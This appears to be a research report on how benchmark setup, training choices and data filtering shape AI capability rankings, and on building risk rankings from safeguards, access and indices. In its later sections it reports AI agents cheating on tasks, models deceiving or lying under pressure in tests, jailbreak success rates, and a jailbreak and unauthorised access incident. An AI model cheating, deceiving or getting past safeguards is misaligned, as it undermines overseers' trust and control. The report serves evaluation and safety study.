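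Changing the harness usually affects scores less on coding tests than on ARC-AGI-3. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, found that a change of harness moved a model's pass rate by 0 to 8 points, though the tokens used per solved task differed by up to 40 times. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) compared three open-weight models in three harnesses and found that the choice of harness mainly affected cost. The exception was Inkling, which scored 5.8 to 7.5 points lower in one harness than in the other two.

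The effect can be larger when a model has little room for its working record. *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) tested a harness that shortened old tool results as the space filled up and stepped in when the model repeated itself or stalled. With this harness, the same model solved 72 of 169 tasks instead of 43.

Running every model in the same harness removes differences between harnesses but isn't entirely neutral. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) notes that developers reportedly train some models, including Claude, for use with particular harnesses. A common harness is better for comparing models on equal terms, while each model's best harness is closer to what a capable attacker would use. A reversal that appears under both conditions is much more convincing than one that appears under only one.

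### Effort settings and repeated attempts

A model's score also depends on how long it is allowed to reason. *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them* (2026) found that models overtake one another as the token limit rises, so a single benchmark can produce several rankings. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) also found that the order changed as the limit varied from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. A low limit probably hurts models that reason at length, because a model that runs out of tokens before it answers gets no credit for its reasoning.

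Unequal inference budgets can create a false reversal, because extra compute helps more in some domains than in others. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that raising budgets beyond those usually published improved scores considerably on FrontierMath and cyber tests, but much less on two software engineering benchmarks. Suppose model B scores 2 points higher than model A in both mathematics and software when their budgets are equal. If only A then gets a larger budget, which adds 6 points in mathematics and 1 in software, A will lead by 4 points in mathematics and trail by 1 in software.

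Giving both models the same setting doesn't fully solve the problem. *ReasonLab* (2026) found that turning reasoning on helped GPT-5.4 six times as much as it helped Claude Sonnet 4. The models could therefore rank differently with reasoning on for both than with it off for both.

Taking the best of several results also inflates a model's score. If a model performs equally well at six settings and each score has random error with a standard deviation of 3 points, the highest of the six will be about 3.8 points too high on average. A rival's score from a single run has no such upward bias. In *InfoOrgBench* (2026), choosing the best of three runs on each task added 4.5 points to a model's score. Choosing the best run required the reference answers, and combining the runs without them brought almost no gain.

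Published scores can also change after release. TNW reports that Fortune found OpenAI had changed five figures in its Astra launch post. One was Fable 5.1's FrontierMath score, which went from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%. These percentages match 36, 32 and 34 correct answers out of the 41 problems in Tier 4, so Astra's lead went from four problems to eight and then to six. OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations have noise of a few percentage points, depending on the checkpoint, harness and run.

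### Test content

If a test's answers were in a model's training data, the model's score rises in that domain only, which looks just like a specialised strength. Testing the models on new problems can show whether their ranking holds. On ExploitBench, Astra stayed well ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol when OpenAI switched to recent vulnerabilities. Both models scored much lower, but the new problems may have been harder, so the drop alone isn't evidence of contamination.

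Developers can also tune a model to a benchmark without training on its answers. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models do this more aggressively, which could make the gap with closed models look smaller than it is. Private tests reduce both problems, though luck in the choice of tasks affects their results too.

Category labels can cause a different kind of mistake. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Benchmarks* groups three kinds of work under coding: answering questions about a body of code, changing the code, and working through a command line. These are its September results for two OpenAI models in Codex:

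| Part of the coding index | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench 4.0) | 56% | 37% |
| Questions about code (SWE-Atlas-QnA) | 62% | 54% |
| Changes to code (DeepSWE) | 68% | 72% |

An index made only of DeepSWE would put the older model first, but its 4-point lead there is only about five of the 113 tasks and may be luck. Even so, the size of Astra's advantage depends on what "coding" includes. The command-line tasks also cover security and scientific computing, so part of a lead in "coding" could come from hacking skill.

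A broad label such as "coding" can also hide a reversal. Astra and Fable 5.1 tied at 62 on the coding index, but Astra led by 59% to 52% on Terminal-Bench in Artificial Analysis's separate test of general capability. If Astra has a similar lead on the command-line part of the coding index, Fable 5.1 must be ahead on at least one of the other two parts.

### How well the reported reversals hold up

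None of the reversals between two named models passes every check. The best-supported claim is about model families over several generations:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Claude models have been relatively stronger in software than in mathematics | Well supported |
| GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 in mathematics but trailed it in software | Plausible |
| Astra led in exploit development but trailed in software | Plausible |
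| Kimi K2 Thinking beat Claude Opus 4 in mathematics but lost in cyber and software | Plausible |
| OpenAI models lead in laboratory knowledge, and Claude models lead OpenAI's in interpreting biological data | Plausible |
| Claude Mythos Preview led on cyber ranges but trailed GPT-5.5 on isolated challenges | Unsupported |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro beat Claude Opus 4.6 in mathematics but lost in cyber | Unsupported |

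The pattern of Claude models being strong in software and weak in mathematics is well supported because it has recurred. Epoch AI found the software strength in most generations, which is unlikely to be luck. Claude Opus 4.6's 48-point deficit on Olympiad proofs is also too large for a slightly lower reasoning setting to explain. But the weakness in mathematics may be fading, so the pattern doesn't establish how any two current models compare.

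The evidence for a reversal between Astra and Fable 5.1 is stronger in mathematics than in software. Astra had a record Math-ECI, and if it solved 40 Tier 4 problems to Fable 5.1's 34, Fisher's test gives a p-value of about 0.06. The software evidence depends on a 3-point gap that other coding tests don't confirm. That gap also limits the claim about exploit development, although Astra's 12-point lead over Claude Mythos 5.1 on ExploitGym's 898 problems is far too large to be sampling error.

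Only CAISI has measured Kimi K2 Thinking's reversal against Opus 4, but all five of its tests are consistent with it. On the two mathematics tests combined, Kimi solved about 79 of 88 problems and Opus 4 about 68 (p roughly 0.04). The main doubt is contamination, because Kimi came out later in 2025 and its training data was more likely to include that year's contest problems. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Opus 4.6 were effectively tied in mathematics, so only the cyber deficit in the claimed reversal between them is well supported.

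In biology, the two results behind the apparent reversal come from different testers, and Claude Opus 5's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol in data analysis is small when both models use the same harness. How refusals are scored adds further doubt. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that counting refusals as failures moved Claude Fable 5 from second place to 94th on the science test GPQA Diamond.

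## Why model families have different strengths

Claude's lasting relative strength in software needs an explanation. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI describes two worlds that could produce today's benchmark scores, one "deep" and one "contingent". In the deep world, one underlying ability determines a model's performance on seemingly unrelated tasks. Developers can only raise that ability, which improves the model at everything. In the contingent world, models have many independent abilities, and each takes separate work to improve. Models still get better across the board because customers want many abilities and developers fund work on all of them.

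Burnham points out that AI has looked like each world at different times. AlphaGo was superhuman at Go and useless for anything else. Early large language models learned only to predict web text, yet they beat specialised programs at many language tasks.

Benchmark scores would look much the same whether one general ability raises them all or developers improve each domain separately. Suppose a developer runs ten unrelated training programmes, and each adds five points a year in its own domain. All ten scores rise together, so a statistical analysis would find a strong general factor even though the domains share no ability. The large general component in Epoch AI's benchmark data is therefore compatible with either explanation. Psychologists have had a similar dispute about human intelligence. Krakauer notes that some theories accept the general factor as a pattern in test scores but deny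 that a single mental capacity causes it.

The accounts do imply different things about how models will change:

| | Deep | Contingent |
|---|---|---|
| A family's strengths and weaknesses | Small and short-lived | Last as long as the developer's priorities |
| New training effort in a weak domain | Improves other domains too | Improves mainly that domain |
| Hazard skills that nobody trains | Rise with general ability | Rise only if they overlap with a trained skill |

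### Claude's software strength and mathematics gap

Claude's lasting strength in software fits the contingent account better. Burnham thinks the strength matches Anthropic's apparent priorities, since the company has focused on agentic coding and its models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics. But the strength is small. Claude Fable 5.1's software score was three points above its overall score, a gap equal to about 11 weeks of progress at the frontier's recent pace.

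The mathematics gap is harder to interpret. It narrowed relative to Claude's own overall level, then closed in June when Claude Fable 5 took the lead on FrontierMath. In the contingent account, Anthropic probably started putting more work into mathematics. In the deep account, Fable 5 was more capable overall, and the earlier weakness was partly noise. Outsiders can't tell which is right without knowing how Anthropic divided its training effort.

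The mathematics gap reopened in September because OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set a record, which doesn't mean Claude got worse. A lead that switches between developers within months could be the short-lived kind that the deep account predicts, or the two developers could have improved their mathematics training at different times.

Burnham considers the Claude pattern weak evidence for the contingent account. He gives more weight to developers' heavy spending on specialised training data, such as practice environments for particular industries. Developers would have less reason to buy this data if one kind of training improved everything. But he acknowledges that the specialised training might generalise very well.

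### Does training in one domain improve others?

Researchers can test this more directly by training a model in one domain and measuring its performance in others. Most of these experiments use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training makes successful approaches more likely.

*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 20 open-weight models that did well in mathematics and found that most had not made similar gains in other domains. The researchers then trained one model, Qwen3-14B, on mathematics problems alone. Reinforcement learning raised its score on the programming test LiveCodeBench from 29.7% to 40.6% and on graduate-level science questions from 42.6% to 57.7%. When they instead trained it to imitate a stronger model's worked solutions, its programming score fell to 21.9%. The training method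 may therefore affect a model family's strengths as much as the subject it is trained on does.

Some domains benefit from other domains' training much more than others. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Domains Interact*, trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, separately on 5,000 problems from each of four domains. These are the gains in percentage points:

| Training data | Mathematics | Science | Logic | Puzzles |
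|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 25.7 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 3.8 |
| Science | 20.8 | 27.3 | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| Logic | 24.2 | 13.4 | 76.6 | 3.4 |
| Puzzles | 18.2 | 18.5 | 12.8 | 26.7 |

The logic and puzzle columns look like the contingent world, but the mathematics column looks like the deep world, because any training helped there almost as much as training on mathematics. Yang and colleagues suggest that the model had seen so much mathematics in pretraining (its initial training on a huge collection of text) that almost any later practice brought out its mathematical skill.

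*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (Cheng, Hao and colleagues, 2025) found the same division with six domains and larger models. Mathematics, code and science improved with training in other domains, while logic, predicting what a program will do, and reading tables mostly needed training in the same domain. Even within mathematics and code, hard tasks gained less than easy ones from training in other domains, which matters for frontier models because only hard tasks still separate them.

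Training mainly on hard problems can even lower a model's scores in other domains. When Cheng, Hao and colleagues trained a model on mainly difficult mathematics instead of the full range, it scored 5.9 points higher on the AIME 2024 contest but 9.2 points lower on HumanEval, a fairly easy programming test. Specialisation is avoidable, though, since training on all six of the study's domains together generally matched or beat training on one.

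The order of training can also create a weakness. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, a model trained on science and then on mathematics lost 12.9 points in science. A model trained in the reverse order scored 2.5 points higher in science than one trained on science alone. A developer could therefore make a model weak in one domain by accident.

The starting model matters too. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, gave two models reinforcement learning on the same 48,000 mathematics problems:

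| Test | Change for Qwen3-14B | Change for Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | +18.8 | +2.5 |
| CodeContests (programming) | +2.6 | −3.4 |
| ACPBench (planning) | +11.8 | −4.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | +4.9 | −2.2 |
| ToolUse (using software tools) | −8.2 | +9.3 |

Outside mathematics, the two models changed in opposite directions on all five of these tests except the contest. This may be partly because Gemma had already been trained to follow instructions, while Qwen had only been pretrained. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) found that after training on code, a model with instruction training improved on most other tasks, but the version without it sometimes did worse because it picked up the rigid format of the code problems.

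Cheng, Huang and colleagues think reinforcement learning mainly changes which strategies a model uses. They compared Qwen's answers to 240 questions before and after training. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, although 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that hadn't appeared in 16 earlier attempts. On this view, mathematics training improves performance in another domain if the same strategies work there, and hurts it if that domain requires strategies that the training made rarer.

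This supports a view between the two accounts, that domains improve together to the extent that they share strategies and pretraining data. The evidence is limited because these models have at most 32 billion parameters and most are Qwen models. Cheng, Hao and colleagues note that Qwen models can improve at mathematics even when researchers reward random or wrong answers, an effect that is much weaker in other families. Some of the gains from unrelated training may therefore be specific to Qwen.

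### Filtering can remove a dangerous skill

A developer can also deliberately make a model weak in one domain by removing text on that subject from the pretraining data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters after filtering out text related to biological threats. Their stronger filter removed 8 to 9% of documents. On one version of a test of knowledge relevant to biological weapons, the filtered models did no better than chance, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities. The models' knowledge of the subject stayed low even after further training on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been removed.

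Anthropic's own published experiment had a smaller effect. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports that filtering lowered a model's score on questions about weapons from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would give 25%, so filtering removed a third of the model's advantage over chance. Scores for code, prose and general knowledge didn't fall significantly.

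The gap created by filtering training data may grow as models get larger. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual pieces of medical text instead of whole documents. At 1.8 billion parameters, a model trained on unfiltered data could match the filtered model on medical text with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. The difference in computing power was smaller for smaller models. If this trend continued at frontier scale, a highly capable model could be far worse in a filtered domain than its general score suggests.

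Developers already filter the training data of some models. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), the training data for the biology model Evo 2 leaves out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include animals and plants. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) quotes OpenAI as saying it filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge from the training data of an open-weight model.

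Claude trails OpenAI's models on laboratory knowledge but beats them at interpreting biological data. Filtering dangerous information out of training data could produce this pattern. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models could still use such information when it was in the prompt, and BioSecBench-Function, where Claude models did best, also gives agents the data they need. But OpenAI filters some of its training data too, so filtering could explain the difference only if Anthropic removed more. Neither company has published enough detail to check.

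### Images and cyber training

A model's score on the Virology Capabilities Test also depends on how well it interprets images, because about two-thirds of the questions include one. Claude models have been relatively weak on visual tests. A model family could therefore score lower on the virology test because of its image training, even if its biology knowledge matched that of its rivals. Comparing models on only the 101 questions without images would help separate biology knowledge from image skill.

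People disagree about whether Anthropic trained for cyber skills. *Thoughts On Claude Mythos* (2026), an openly speculative essay by an outsider, argues that Claude Mythos Preview was probably trained with reinforcement learning on cyberattacks. Hacking suits this kind of training because a program can check whether an attack worked, and there is plenty of open-source software to practise on. The model's largest gains were also in cyber, with smaller gains in software and even smaller ones in most other areas.

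*Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* instead reports that Anthropic didn't train the model on security tasks and that its security skills came from training in coding, reasoning and autonomy. The UK AI Security Institute's view that cyber skill is largely a by-product of such training supports this account. The pattern of gains is weak evidence against it, because exploiting software depends so heavily on coding that a model that gets better at coding might get better at exploiting software too.

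Even if the cyber skill was a by-product, that wouldn't establish the deep account, because coding and hacking overlap so much that the contingent account also predicts a by-product. A hazard skill that overlaps little with coding or reasoning, such as hands-on laboratory technique, would be a better test.

The essay also predicts that existing open-weight models could reach similar cyber ability within a year, because the main constraint is the supply of practice environments rather than the size of the base model. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 provides some support for this. It is much better than GLM-5.2 at developing exploits, and the improvement came from further training on the same base model.

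### Predicting rank in an untested hazard domain

How well a model's rank in one domain predicts its rank in another depends on which account is closer to the truth. Take again the simple model in which general ability has standard deviation g and the domain-specific deviations have standard deviation s. In the deep world s is close to zero, and in the contingent world it is large. Let v = g² + s² and r = g²/v. If model A leads model B by x points in a tested domain, the chance that A also leads in an untested one is

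Φ(rx / √(2v(1 − r²)))

The table gives this chance for two groups, the four leading models of October 2026 (g = 1.5) and models released over several years (g = 15):

| Domain-specific deviation, s | 3-point lead among the October leaders | 10-point lead among models from several years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99.7% | Nearly 100% |
| 2 | 63% | 99% |
| 4 | 52% | 88% |

One good test is enough to rank the leading models in every domain if the deep account is nearly right. If the contingent account is nearly right, a 3-point lead predicts the order in an untested domain little better than a coin toss, though a large lead is informative under either account. Astra's uneven September scores suggest that s is well above 0.5, but they may not be typical.

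Under the contingent account, testers can improve the prediction by choosing a domain that shares skills with the hazard. If a model's deviations in the two domains have correlation c, r becomes (g² + cs²)/v. With s = 4 and c = 0.5, a model with a 3-point lead among the October leaders has a 63% chance of leading in the hazard domain, up from 52%. Software engineering is therefore probably a better guide to autonomous AI research than to virology.

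Even closely related tests can mislead. GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, but Epoch AI found that it did not do so in exploit development. Filtering training data and deliberately training a hazardous skill cause larger errors, because they change that skill without changing related scores much. The formula treats each model's deviation as random, so it can't account for a developer removing virology from the training data or adding thousands of hacking exercises.

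Burnham suggests testing the two accounts by giving models an unusual benchmark unlike anything they saw in training and checking whether their scores follow general capability. This is difficult for outsiders because they don't know what the models were trained on. Developers do know, so they could test their own models on hazard skills they deliberately left out of training.

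## From capability orderings to a risk ranking

A frontier model's risk depends on its capabilities, who can use it, and how well its safeguards work, so even a perfect capability ranking wouldn't rank models by risk.

### What turns capability into risk

A simple formula for the expected harm from misuse of a model in hazard domain i is

Rᵢ = nᵢ × bᵢ × uᵢ × Hᵢ

Here n is the number of serious attempts by people with access to the model, and b is the chance that an attempt gets past its safeguards. The third term, u, is how much the model's help raises an attacker's chance of success, and H is the harm a successful attack would do. Capability tests provide evidence only about u.

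The formula also fits harm that a model causes by its own actions. In that case, n is the number of times the model could do harm, b is the chance that it tries and nobody stops it, and u is its chance of success. The value of b then depends partly on the model's tendencies, such as how readily it cheats or deceives.

Because the four terms multiply, a large difference in one can outweigh a smaller difference in another. If one model gives attackers twice as much help as another but its safeguards fail a tenth as often, it poses less risk, all else being equal.

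The terms in the formula are hard to estimate. Outsiders rarely know how many people try to misuse a model. Nobody has a reliable figure for how much worse an engineered epidemic would be than an attack on a power grid. Even u is uncertain, because benchmarks measure it only indirectly. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* summarises an international review that found substantial uncertainty about how much models raise the real-world risk from biological and chemical weapons, given the practical barriers to producing them.

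### One Claude model, two levels of risk

Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 have the same underlying model, so any test that both fully attempt should give them the same rank. But anyone can use Fable 5.2, while organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research have to apply for Mythos 5.2, which has looser safeguards. Their risks therefore differ. Fable 5.2 has far more potential attackers (n), which raises its risk, but each has a smaller chance of getting help (b), which lowers it.

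Some invented numbers show how this could work out:

| Version | Serious attempts (n) | Chance of getting past safeguards (b) | Attempts that get the model's help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 1,000 | 1% | 10 |
| Restricted | 5 | 80% | 4 |
| Public, after a working jailbreak spreads | 1,000 | 20% | 200 |

In the first two rows, the version with weaker safeguards poses less risk because few people can reach it. If there were 20 attempts on this restricted version instead of five, it would pose more risk than the other version. Nobody outside Anthropic has the figures to say which case better describes Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2.

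The third row resembles what happened with Claude Fable 5 in June. Anthropic released the model to the public on 9 June, and three days later the US government restricted it because of a cybersecurity jailbreak (a technique for getting past a model's safeguards). According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*, the government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, after Anthropic had dealt with the problem, and users regained access the next day. The episode involved a safeguard, so a capability ranking would have been the same before and after it.

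Access restrictions can also fail. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #72* reports that a third-party contractor got unauthorised access to Anthropic's Mythos model in the spring. Access can also change quickly when the model has not. According to *AISN #77*, OpenAI first gave GPT-5.6 only to trusted partners, at the US government's request, and then opened it to the public on 9 July, which would have made a risk ranking from the week before out of date.

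### Rankings of safeguards

FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that safeguard strength varies more than a hundredfold across four leading models. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were the hardest to jailbreak, and Grok 4.5 was the easiest. In a risk ranking, a difference that large could easily outweigh the capability gaps between leading models.

Other safeguard rankings disagree about who comes first. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, collected several public safety benchmarks in May 2026 for Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Higher scores are better on all three of these:

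| Benchmark | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | GLM 5.1 | Qwen 3.6 Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Safety (five tests of harmful or biased answers) | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.98 |
| AIR-Bench (refusals across 314 kinds of risk) | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| TrustLLM (truthfulness, privacy, fairness and more) | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.60 |

Each benchmark has a different leader. Most leads are only a point or two, so the top places on the first two tests are nearly tied. But GLM 5.1 ranks first on AIR-Bench and well behind the others on HELM Safety, a difference too large to dismiss. Its high AIR-Bench score is also weak evidence of low risk. The Institute notes that Z.ai releases the weights of its frontier model without tamper-resistant safeguards, so a determined user could remove the refusals that earned it that score.

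To address this, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces the newest safeguard ranking, a Safety Index that combines five evaluations. Closed models are tested through their developers' own services, with whatever filters those have, and open-weight models are run locally without filters, which is roughly how a motivated attacker would access each one.

Artificial Analysis's index averages the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and the share of harmless ones it answers, with more weight on refusals. It includes harmless requests because a model that refused everything would otherwise come first. The choice of weight can change which model ranks higher. Suppose a cautious model refuses 95% of harmful requests and answers 60% of harmless ones, while a more helpful model refuses 85% and answers 95%. With two-thirds of the weight on refusals, the helpful model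 leads 88 to 83, but with 90% on refusals, the cautious model leads 92 to 86.

Sorting requests into only two kinds also ignores differences in who should have access. SecureBio divides the 542 prompts in its refusal test into three groups: topics models should restrict, topics verified researchers should be able to ask about, and topics that should be open to everyone. For the middle group, whether a model should answer depends on who is asking, and a single refusal rate can't reflect that.

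The safeguard ranking may also depend on which layer of protection a tester examines. The early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra without outside filters rarely refused to help evade screening, but SecureBio found that every variant with full production safeguards refused those requests. Ordinary users would not have noticed the weakness, but someone who got around the filters might have met few refusals. Refusal rates can also change after release, so testers need to repeat a safeguard ranking even when the models on it are unchanged.

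### The Risk Index: six tests and a plain average

The Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, ranks models on a Risk Index from 0 to 100, where lower is safer. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* explains that the index is the average of six test scores. These are the scores from May 2026 for four models, as the Future of Life Institute reproduces them, with one added row:

| Test | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Grok 4.3 | GLM 5.1 |
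|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giving in to attacks on AI agents | 44.5 | 41.5 | 90.1 | 75.8 |
| Answering hazardous virology questions | 42.3 | 84.0 | 43.9 | 98.4 |
| Misjudged confidence on academic questions | 28.1 | 41.9 | 42.5 | 58.5 |
| Lying under pressure | 17.1 | 9.9 | 48.3 | 15.8 |
| Deception in text-based scenarios | 56.0 | 52.0 | 53.7 | 56.6 |
| Harmful acts in adventure games | 20.8 | 24.4 | 3.9 | 22.0 |
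| **Risk Index** | **34.8** | **42.3** | **47.1** | **54.5** |
| Average without the virology test | 33.3 | 33.9 | 47.7 | 45.7 |

Further down came Qwen 3.6 Max (56.3), Gemini 3.1 Pro (57.7), DeepSeek V4 Pro (60.2) and Mistral Large (69.3).

Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each come out ahead on three of the six tests. Nearly all of Claude's 7.5-point overall lead comes from the virology questions. Without that test, the lead is 0.6 points, and GLM 5.1 moves ahead of Grok 4.3. Someone who cares mostly about biological misuse could reasonably keep the published order, but someone worried about deception would put GPT-5.5 first.

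Equal weights also don't give the tests equal influence, because a test that barely separates the models has little effect on their order. Scores on the virology questions ran from 42 to 100 across the eight models, while scores for deception in text-based scenarios ran only from 52 to 66.

Missing scores can also distort the ranking. Qwen has no result for attacks on agents, so its average covers only five tests. Grok, DeepSeek and Mistral all scored about 90 on the test Qwen is missing. If Qwen had scored the same, its index would be about 62, and it would fall from fifth place to seventh.

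The index measures safeguards and tendencies and, by design, almost entirely excludes capability, because developers could otherwise present gains in capability as gains in safety. Its ranking differs from the capability rankings. When GPT-5.5 came out, it ranked first on the Center's text and vision capability lists and fourth on the Risk Index, behind three Anthropic models. In late 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro ranked first on both capability lists and ninth on the Risk Index.

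The index can support a claim that one model behaves more safely than another across these six tests, but it can't show which model would do more damage, so its name is a little misleading. It gives the same weight to a model's overconfidence about academic questions as to its willingness to answer hazardous virology questions, and it doesn't measure how well a model can attack a computer network.

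### Indices that keep the hazards apart

The Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, a Chinese project that covers 15 developers, publishes separate risk indices for cyber, biological, chemical and loss of control. It assesses both how capable a model is in each domain and how safely it behaves there. Its first results, for the third quarter of 2025, are too old to rank today's models, but they show differences that a single index could hide. The GPT and Claude families had consistently low risk in all four domains, while other families had a problem in one particular domain. Risk rose sharply for xAI's Grok in loss of control and for Tencent's Hunyuan in biology.

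The highest recorded risk also grew unevenly over the preceding year, by 17% in chemistry and 50% in loss of control, a difference that an average of the four domains would not have shown.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, gives newer results. For chemical and biological weapons, it measures how often a single jailbreak attempt succeeds. For loss of control, it measures how often an AI agent cheats on ordinary tasks. Lower is better on all three:

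| Model (November 2026) | Chemical | Biological | Cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 8.0% |

The three models rank in the same order on every measure. One model dominates another when it scores at least as high in every domain and higher in at least one. The term usually refers to capability, but it also applies to safeguards. Here GPT-6.2 Astra dominates the other two, though its lead over Sol may be within the margin of error. No weighting of these measures could put Neon ahead of Astra.

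That still doesn't settle which model poses the least risk. Neon's chemical safeguards failed about four times as often as Astra's, so Astra would pose less risk per attempt only if it gave a successful attacker less than four times as much help as Neon would. Astra's safeguard advantage also shrinks if attackers keep trying. If attempts were independent, at least one of ten would succeed 13% of the time against Astra and 44% of the time against Neon. With a hundred attempts, those figures would rise to 76% for Astra and almost 100% for Neon. Developers can ban accounts that keep sending such requests, so the risk also depends on how quickly they do so.

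Cheating is only a rough proxy for loss of control, since an agent that games a coding test isn't trying to escape supervision. But cheating rates do show that tendencies vary independently of capability. Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen, released within a week of Neon, cheated in 18.6% of runs, more than twice Neon's rate.

### Grades for companies

The Future of Life Institute grades companies instead of models. It gathers evidence on 37 indicators in six domains, and seven outside experts turn the evidence into letter grades. Each expert decides how much weight to give the indicators within a domain, and not every expert grades every domain. The Institute averages the experts' grades for each domain, then averages the six domains. These are the results from July 2026, with three of the six domains:

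| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B− | B− |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D− | C− |
| Z.ai | D− (0.88) | F | C− | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− (0.87) | F | C− | D− |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D− | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D− | F |
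| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F |

Anthropic leads five of the six domains, and OpenAI leads the sixth, risk assessment, by less than a letter grade. Lower down, the order changes more between domains. Z.ai clearly beats xAI on current harms but trails it on risk assessment and safety frameworks, so their overall order depends on how much each domain counts. Meta's low grade for current harms warrants some caution, because its model had no scores on any of the four safety benchmarks in that domain.

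Many of the indicators concern a company's conduct, such as its protections for whistleblowers, its rewards for people who report flaws, and whether it has signed various codes. None of these measures how capable its models are. A company with good policies and a very dangerous model can therefore get a higher grade (C+) than a small company with poor policies and a weak model (F). eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) similarly describes the index as more useful for judging vendors' governance than for ranking products.

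Company grades also can't distinguish between two versions of one model. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 would share Anthropic's grade, although their access and safeguards are very different. The evidence stops at 3 June 2026, before the release of Fable 5 or any GPT-6 model.

Mistral, which finished last, told Axios that the report penalises open-source work, because businesses that use its open-weight models can build in the controls they need (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026). This is partly fair, because Mistral's grade doesn't reflect the controls its customers add. But malicious users can leave those controls out. Open weights also can't fully explain Mistral's grade, because Z.ai releases its frontier weights too and finished above xAI, which keeps its own closed.

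Eight of the nine companies also have a model on the Risk Index. Company grade and Risk Index put these eight in the same order, except that Google DeepMind and xAI swap places. Google DeepMind is third by company grade and sixth by Risk Index, and xAI is sixth and third. The rank correlation is 0.79, but some of that agreement arises because the Institute uses the Risk Index as one of its 37 indicators. The swap makes sense, because Grok 4.3 did well on the virology questions and the adventure games, while the experts criticised xAI for having no evident safety team.

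### How the weights decide the order

None of these rankings avoids the basic problem of combining several hazards into one order. Take three imaginary models with scores out of ten for dangerous capability, where higher means more dangerous. Their access and safeguards are identical. The last three columns give weighted averages, with the remaining weight split equally between the other two domains:

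| Model | Cyber | Biology | Autonomy | Equal weights | 0.6 on cyber | 0.6 on biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 5 | 7 | 7.0 | **7.8** | 6.2 |
| B | 6 | 9 | 5 | 6.7 | 6.4 | **7.6** |
| C | 7 | 7 | 8 | **7.3** | 7.2 | 7.2 |

Which model ranks first depends on how the domains are weighted. C leads with equal weights, A overtakes it once cyber has more than 43% of the weight, and B leads once biology has more than half. Better tests couldn't settle the order, because the measurements are the same in every case and contain no error.

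The risk ranking depends on the domain weights because no model dominates another by leading it in every domain. If model A dominated model B, any set of positive weights would rank A higher. When neither dominates, either can rank higher, because nearly all the weight could go on a domain where it leads. Dominance becomes rarer as the number of domains grows. If two models were equally able overall and a coin toss decided their order in each domain, one would dominate the other 25% of the time with three domains and only 3% of the time with six.

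The weights should come from the harm formula. If a domain score is proportional to u, the right weight for that domain is n × b × H, the number of attempts times the chance that safeguards fail times the severity of the harm. Someone who thinks a pandemic would be a hundred times worse than the worst likely cyberattack, and not much less probable, should put nearly all the weight on biology. Someone who thinks cyberattacks are common and successful biological attacks almost impossible should put nearly all of it on cyber. Both are judgements about the world outside the model, and experts disagree about them.

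Since n and b also differ between models, the weights can't be the same for all of them. A model with excellent biology filters and poor cyber filters needs a low weight on its biology score and a high one on its cyber score. A published index with fixed weights doesn't account for these differences.

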